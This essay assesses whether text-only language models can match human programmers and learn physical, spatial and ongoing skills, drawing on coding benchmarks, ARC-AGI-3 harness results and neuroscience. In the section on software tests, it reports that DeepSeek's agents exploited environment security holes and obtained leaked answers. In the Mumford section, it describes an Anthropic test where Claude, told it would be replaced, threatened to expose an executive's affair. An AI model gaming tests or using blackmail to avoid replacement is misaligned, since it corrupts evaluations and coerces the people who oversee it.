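The four-premise argument implies that text-trained models will fall short of human-level programming however far developers scale them. Most of the best-known programming models aren't a clean test of this, because their training data also includes images. When Claude or GPT repairs a program, a defender of the argument can reply that the images supplied something that text lacks, which they couldn't say about a model trained on text alone.

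### Text-only models and their rivals

Two recent series, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, come close to this ideal, and anyone can download their parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training corpus of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and mentions image input only as future work. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning.

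The evidence for the GLM series, made by the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is less direct. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, lists GLM-5 as accepting and producing only text, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists the August 2026 version the same way. These listings don't show what the models trained on. Both series may also have learned from web text written by models that had trained on images.

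In February 2026, GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, all of which accept images. DeepSeek-V4-Pro later scored 80.6%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.2 points below Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was further behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test, where it scored 67.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%.

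*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares newer models on three versions of Terminal-Bench, the software engineering test DeepSWE, and NL2Repo-Bench, where a model must build a whole code repository from a description.

| Model | Accepts images? | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | NL2Repo-Bench | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | No | 88.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 28.3 | 37.9 |
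| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 87.9 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 88.3 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 90.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 88.8 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 89.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 43.3 | 51.8 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the text-only models are within three points of the best score. Scores differ more on the two hardest tests, but image input doesn't explain the ranking. GLM-5.3 scored three times as high as Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and came within two points of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 leads both hard tests by a wide margin, but its size, data or further training could explain that lead as easily as image input.

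DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which trained on images from the start, beat the text-only DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all five tests. This is weak evidence that training on images improves coding, because the two models were about equally good at coding before reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek says the changes it made in the later training were to the data and tasks. Images do help with web design, since the newer model can look at a screenshot of a page it has built and correct the layout.

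These figures come from the models' developers, and the models differ in many ways besides their use of images. They show that a model without image input can come close to the best image-trained models, so images don't explain most of the success. A later comparison in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is consistent with this, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.3% and Kimi K3 88.2% on a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro.

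The comparison may soon be impossible to repeat with leading models. According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), Zhipu added image input to its main series in November. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reported that the company had not yet published test results for the new model, so the effect of image input on its coding is unknown.

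### Programming contests

Programming contest problems specify exactly what a program must do, and submissions are checked against hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. The problems were new, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. However, OpenAI's models also train on images, so the result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

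DeepSeek estimated that its text-only model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have a rating of 3206 on the contest site Codeforces, which would put it 23rd among the site's human competitors. The company took 114 problems from 14 top-division contests and had the model write 32 solutions to each. For each problem, it then drew ten of the solutions at random and submitted them in random order. When the model solved a problem, it received the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts.

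The estimate has weaknesses. The contests took place between May and November 2025, months before the model's release, so its training text may have included the problems or discussions of them. DeepSeek also judged the solutions using its own experts' tests. But even a rating several hundred points lower would be higher than those of most people who enter such contests.

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro's written-out reasoning was switched off, its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems, fell from 93.5% to 56.8%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, fell only from 80.6% to 73.6%. The second drop was probably smaller because a model repairing software works in up to 500 steps, running commands and reading the results, so it has a written record to build on even when it doesn't reason at length first.

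### Repairing software, and the trouble with the tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix that passes tests based on the fix the project's programmers made. The best model in the original study solved 1.96% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for quality. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a difference in difficulty can't plausibly account for such a large rise.

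In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the subset's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved every other task in the subset would score about 84%, and leading models were already close to that. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability.

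Faulty tests lower a good model's score and familiar problems raise it, but nobody knows how much either has changed a given model's score. OpenAI audited the newer SWE-bench Pro and found flawed tasks there too. The hard subset in the Beam report leaves out ambiguous tasks and keeps only tasks that at least two of five model families had failed.

Models can also pass a programming test without solving the problem. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) exploited security holes in their environment, and some obtained leaked answers from a service that supplies software packages. When testing the finished model, the company blocked internet access and removed each project's revision history, which might contain the real fix, but it still saw attempts to cheat.

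Private tasks avoid some of these problems. DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from its own engineers, including new features, bug fixes and rewrites, and kept 30 after checking them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, a difference of one task. DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for daily coding. Of these, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. Their complaints may be more informative than their approval, since they were judging their employer's product. They mentioned trivial mistakes, misreadings of vague instructions and occasional overthinking.

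In *DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often wrote code that closely resembled the correct answer but didn't work. The model was good at continuing an established pattern and weakest at translating between English and code, where it succeeded on 29.3% of first attempts.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

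A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for 12 hours and be trusted with the result. It fails half of such tasks. How well it does on shorter ones depends on how quickly success falls with length. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. With a horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is

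$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

With $h = 12$, the model completes 94% of tasks that take a person one hour, but only about 10% of those that take a 40-hour week. It reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The steep trend in horizons is therefore compatible with the complaints about reliability.

The values for 2026 are uncertain because METR's tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The models at the top of its list accept images, so the horizons are evidence about language-model systems in general but provide little evidence about what models can learn from text alone.

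### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he used Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

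The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the process. Sumner split the work among four copies of the project, with 16 instances of Claude working on each. He told them not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and two further reviews checked each change for faults before the system saved it. None of the code compiled at first. Claude fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours, roughly one error for every 335 lines of the original.

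Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. In July, the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Willison (2026) concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices.

No single engineer could translate that much code in 11 days. But translation is unusually well suited to a model, because the old program specifies almost everything the new one should do. Sumner also decided that the rewrite was worth doing, divided up the work and changed the set-up when it ran too slowly. The account therefore shows what an expert directing many copies of a model can do, but not how well the model would choose or plan such a project. It also covers only one project, which succeeded, and was written by someone with an interest in that success.

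### More code than finished software

If models program so well, companies that use them should be producing much more software, and they are certainly producing more code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise was 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% once they also had agents that work on their own.

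The number of releases rose far less, by about 30% according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the study. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps.

They put a number on this, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A low value means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If both matter equally, which is an assumption made here only for illustration, output $Y$ depends on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$ as

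$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If AI effort ($A$) and human effort both start at 1 and $A$ rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%, because human effort stays the same.

The effect looks smaller still across all developers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits, and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to the summary of their published data, this raises quarterly output by 3.6%, a figure that covers both people who barely use the tools and people who depend on them.

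Code review is one of the bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x" productivity mandate. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

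The company accepted AI-written requests as often as others, even though the AI-written ones were larger. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance and drew about 9% more comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The equal acceptance rate is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of quality when people look at fewer of the changes.

The lower review rate may be due to people's habits as much as to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. Human review fell below 30% for contributors the study calls fleet operators, but they had received less review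 even before coding agents existed.

Neither these figures nor automated tests measure maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change the code later. A repair that copies the same rule into five places can pass every test, and the problem appears only when someone changes the rule and misses a copy. Experienced reviewers look for problems like this, so reducing human review removes one of the few checks on maintainability.

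### Which parts of programming are at human level

Models have reached human-level skill in contest programming by the standard set at the start of this report, which requires a model to succeed at least as often as a stated group of people. OpenAI's system succeeded at least as often as the world's best student teams on new problems, and a text-only model probably does at least as well as all but a few dozen people on Codeforces.

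Models' skill at repairing software is harder to compare with people's, because the usual tests have no human score. People fixed every fault in SWE-bench, but they usually knew the project and had no time limit. A fairer comparison would be with a competent programmer who has never seen the code and has an afternoon to fix it. Text-only models that solve four-fifths of such tasks may well match that programmer, but nobody has shown this. Sumner's account suggests that models can translate a large program faster than people can, at least under expert direction.

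Text-trained models do not yet seem able to do a professional programmer's whole job. The best score by a text-only model on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is 28.3%, and models trained on images also fail most of its tasks. Evidence on software releases suggests that people still do the parts of the work that limit how much software gets finished. Some of them may do this work because their employers don't trust the models, rather than because the models would fail.

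### Whether the failures look like a missing brain function

Language models do best at programming contests, which pack the most difficult reasoning into the fewest lines. DeepSeek's developers complain about vague instructions, and DevBench finds the greatest weakness in moving between English and code. This pattern is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if a language model were a language network without the systems for reasoning. Such a model should understand what people ask for but get the logic wrong, so it should do worst at contests.

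This pattern matches how the models are trained better than it matches how the brain works. A computer can check contest answers, so developers can apply reinforcement learning to contest problems on a huge scale. It is much harder to check automatically whether a program does what a customer meant or will be easy to change later.

Failures on long tasks give the argument more support, because some of them, such as losing track of a goal or overlooking a constraint, can reasonably be described as weak executive control. But the weakness would also have to persist as training on text continues. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* provides a test of this, because the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9% on DeepSWE, up from 46.2% for GLM-5.2, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 4.6%.

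Those are the developer's own results, and its additional training probably included many tasks similar to the tests. Still, if text-based training could not supply a function, that function should not improve this much without a new base model, more parameters or any pictures. The gains suggest that much of the remaining weakness on long tasks is a matter of degree and that developers can reduce it with more training of the right kind, though they don't show that next-token prediction is enough by itself.

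## Skills that written text records poorly

Programming suits a text-trained model unusually well, because code is text and a computer can check it. The four-premise argument might therefore be stronger for skills whose results are not text, such as folding a shirt or judging whether a sofa will fit through a door.

A model could lack such a skill because its training text doesn't contain the necessary information, which images or recordings of movement might supply. It could also lack the skill because its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't keep what it learns while working. Premise 4 concerns missing information. Fixed parameters are a separate problem, since a model trained on video has them too.

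### Seeing and spatial reasoning

Visual areas at the back of the brain send information forward along two main routes. The route to the temporal lobe serves mainly to recognise objects, and the route to the parietal lobe mainly to locate them and guide movement. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described D.F., a woman with brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning who could not report how a slot was tilted. When they asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned the card to the correct angle. Her brain was using spatial information that she could not put into words, and such information is unlikely to end up in a text.

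Language is also slow. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, according to Xie and Alanwar. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, so one second of that signal would take about three days to read aloud. Much of the signal is repetitive, but descriptions still tend to leave out exact shapes and positions.

Text still conveys a good deal about how things look. Xie and Alanwar cite research on people born blind, who learn what animals look like through language. Their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions and is weakest on colour. People born blind are an imperfect comparison for a text-trained model, because they also learn about shape and space by touching things and moving around.

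Training on images can fill some of the gap. In the experiments that added images to training, the clearest benefit was on spatial puzzles, including those written entirely in words. But a model that accepts images doesn't always use them. Xie and Alanwar gave six such models pictures and text that conflicted. The models gave more weight to whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11 to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. A model's failure on a visual question is therefore weak evidence that it needed more visual data.

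Text can also describe a layout exactly by giving the coordinates of everything in it, but people seldom write these down because they can look at the layout instead. When a test does supply the coordinates, lack of sight can't explain a model's failure.

### Acting with a body

The motor cortex is a strip of the frontal lobe that sends signals down the spinal cord to the muscles. The cerebellum, below the back of the cortex, helps correct movements as they happen. People with damage to it can still move but tend to overshoot and stagger. The basal ganglia, deep inside the brain, help select actions and strengthen those that lead to rewards. Practice changes all three, but people can describe very little of what they have learned, as with the small steering corrections that keep a bicycle upright.

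Developers of robot models often start with a pretrained language model, which provides knowledge about words and objects, and add a component that turns camera images into a form the model can process. They then train the whole system on recordings of robots at work, which pair the images and a written instruction with the robot's arm movements. These recordings provide information that text lacks, such as how far to move the arm when the cup is slightly to the left.

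Robot-control systems can learn movements without learning to follow instructions. Xie and Alanwar trained one on scenes where only the instruction identified the task, and it completed the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects had also identified the task during training, the robot never followed a swapped instruction. A single model trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% on the first kind and 0% on the second with swapped instructions. Another model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%. In the remaining 30% or so, it presumably did the task the layout suggested.

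This failure results from how the robot is trained. It learns to reproduce recorded movements, and if the layout already predicts them, using the instructions doesn't reduce its error any further. A next-token predictor takes the same kind of shortcut when it finds the answer in a nearby sentence. Recordings that pair the same layout with different instructions should make the shortcut less useful, since the robot did follow instructions when nothing else identified the task.

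In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford points out that robots still can't do what a toddler does when it picks up every object in a living room. He thinks that neither hand-written programs nor computation like a language model's suits such tasks, and he sees more promise in LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In this design, an encoder turns the image at time $t$ into a short description $z_t$. A predictor takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ and estimates the next description, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. Training reduces the error

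$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

This error would be zero if the encoder produced the same output for every image, so training needs an extra rule to prevent that. After training, the system can search for actions that lead from a starting image to a desired one.

Like a language model, a JEPA learns by predicting what comes next, but its predictions depend on an action and it can ignore visual details that don't matter. LeCun's team has applied it to simple robotic actions. Mumford thinks it could plausibly teach robots what children learn by age two, but he is unsure about its use in social situations.

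Premise 4 is strongest for physical skills like these. No one has written down the forces and timings needed to fold a shirt, so a model is unlikely to learn them from more text. But robot models have been built on language models, which suggests that developers can add the missing data and keep the language model. A text-trained model might also choose the steps of a job and leave the movements to a separate controller.

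### Mumford on agency and the frontal lobe

Mumford's main concern is agency, which he defines as "the power to act in the real world". He compares a language model to the back of the cortex, which processes the senses and keeps a picture of a person's surroundings. He argues that current models have no counterpart to the frontal lobe, which controls movement and planning and makes up about 35% of the human cortex. In the comparison behind premise 2, the model corresponds instead to the language network, which has three areas in the left frontal lobe. So two writers can match a language model to different parts of the brain and each conclude that the rest is missing.

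Mumford's evidence comes from child development. At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have minds of their own, to remember past events and to imagine future ones. They don't plan like adults until adolescence. Myelin, the insulation around long nerve fibres, forms rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence, and much of it covers the fibres that link sensory areas to the frontal lobe. Mumford infers that agency requires these areas to integrate slowly with the frontal lobe, as well as years of learning from mistakes. He therefore says that an AI office assistant should start as an apprentice.

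The matching dates make the link plausible, but children change in many other ways over the same years. We also can't use the time people need to predict how long a machine would take.

Mumford supports his view of current models with two tests by Anthropic. In one, Claude ran an office vending machine, and an employee jokingly asked it for a cube of tungsten. Claude assumed that many others would want one, ordered a supply and ran out of money. In the other, Claude was an office assistant that learned it would be replaced and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Claude showed poor judgement in both tests, but blackmail requires a goal, an idea of what the victim fears and a plan for using that fear. The second test is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks anything that does the planning work of a frontal lobe.

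Mumford proposes connecting one central language model to several agents, each of which learns a particular job. He doubts that deep learning is well suited to choosing a sequence of actions and thinks the hardest part may be finding training data. A system can learn games by playing against itself, and robots could learn from videos of workers, but the closest thing to a simulation of social life is a novel. Language models have already trained on many novels, but according to Mumford they haven't had the experience of taking part in a group and learning from mistakes that their reading didn't prepare them for.

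### Keeping what one learns

People need the hippocampus, a structure inside the temporal lobe, to form new memories of events. In 1953, a surgeon treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. He still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

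A language model in use resembles Molaison in some ways. It has knowledge from its training and can use what is in the current conversation, but its parameters don't change. Molaison could still learn lasting skills through practice, whereas practice adds no skill to the model's parameters.

Developers' two main substitutes are a longer context, which keeps more of the conversation available, and notes that a harness, the software around the model, saves for later. Notes work well for facts, such as which file contains the login code, but less well for skills that are hard to describe. The model also has to process the notes again each time. Programming is a favourable case here too, because a model can save a procedure as a program and run it later.

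Developers can also train the model further on what happened while it was working. Nothing about text prevents this, so keeping the parameters fixed is partly a choice about how to run models. But new training can damage old abilities, and a model that learns separately from each customer needs separate parameters for each one, or at least separate changes to shared parameters.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that tests whether a model can learn during a task. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning by making moves and watching the results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the non-profit that makes ARC-AGI-3, lists memory, exploration and planning among the abilities the games should require.

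*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes each frame as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. People see the grid on a screen, but the model receives it as text. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model replies with the name of an action or, to click on a cell, the cell's coordinates. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

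ARC-AGI-3 is a spatial test that a model can take without image input. ARC Prize's testing policy allows text-only models, although the leading scores come from models that also accept images. Some other developers also supply images. Karten's *Continual Harness*, for example, describes a harness that provides each frame as both text and an image and stores memories and skills for reuse.

The score rewards learning with few moves. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the model takes $a$, the model's score for completing it is

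$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the easy first level carries one-fifteenth of the weight. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

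The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. An ordinary player does not complete every game, and OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### One model with two harnesses

By September, scores were far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

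The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had found in July that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds at most 42 frames, and a person can take 50 moves to finish a single late level. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score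 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize tested Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
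| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. This suggests that, without the adapter, Astra used much of its reasoning to rediscover what it had already found. The bottom row, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises, is harder to explain this way. With reasoning set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. The way the adapter handles the long record of play probably matters too. ARC Prize relies on single runs, so small differences in the table, and perhaps the odd result that no reasoning beat low effort, may be due to chance.

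Astra could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from its own moves, provided that it could keep track of what it had found. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so what it could not do with the Standard harness was not due to missing training data or a missing part of the network.

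The 37-point gap reflects more than memory, because the harnesses differ in more than one way and the score combines unfinished levels with wasted moves. For example, a model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than people would score about 63%. What Astra learns about a game stays in the saved conversation, so the adapter does not give it lasting memory.

Memory also doesn't explain most of the progress since March. Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the official harness. Part of that gain may come from better notes. Astra developed a compact notation for the turn, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and which way it faces, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. It turned the spatial problem of a maze with guards into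 a programming problem, first writing a program to find routes, then adding others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

### Help from outside the model

A harness can also contain people's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. It had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that such custom harnesses are off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. By that rule, the adapter's two features are acceptable.

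Models may also have trained on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, was developed when the format was already public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its gains were much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. On a game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it. Such training could also explain part of Astra's high score, but not the gap between its scores with the two harnesses.

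The games are also much simpler than a job. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. People finish most of the games within minutes, so the test doesn't measure learning over months.

### Byrnes on open-ended learning

In 2020, Steven Byrnes doubted that a transformer could search for long enough. In 2025, he argued more broadly that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Evolution shaped it for life on the savannah, yet people with the same kind of brain later invented farming, science and computers. Language models learn from records of those inventions, and Byrnes doubts that the models could have produced the inventions from nothing. He expects that a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, will eventually be able to do so.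 He says nobody has found it yet, since simulations based on current theories of the cortex can do very little.

One critic replied that a human brain also can do very little without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults, so a simulation of the right algorithm would fail too without something like a childhood. Byrnes accepted the point about wording and changed his text to say that a correct theory could lead to a capable simulation. But he doubted that a suitable training environment would be hard to build, since curious people with access to a library can teach themselves a subject to expert level. The critic answered that even such people learned language by imitation and depended on books written by others.

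Byrnes's best counterexample was Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. According to Xie and Alanwar, deaf children at a newly expanded school turned the signs they used at home into a structured language within two cohorts. Signers who had joined the community before about age ten made the innovations. The case supports both sides, because no adult taught the children the grammar, but they needed one another to develop it.

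Astra's results weaken any claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules without instructions, but they don't weaken Byrnes's argument, which is about knowledge that accumulates over years and opens up new subjects. A defender of language models can reply that human knowledge also accumulates largely outside the brain, in books and tools, and that models can add to a shared store of notes and programs. But a person who studies those books is changed by them, whereas a model with fixed parameters has to look everything up again.

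That difference would remain even if developers trained the model on every existing video and robot recording, but it would shrink if they regularly trained the model on its own experience, even if that experience were all text. GLM-5.3's gains on long programming tasks came from further training of this general kind, but the developer did this training before release, not while the model was working for users.
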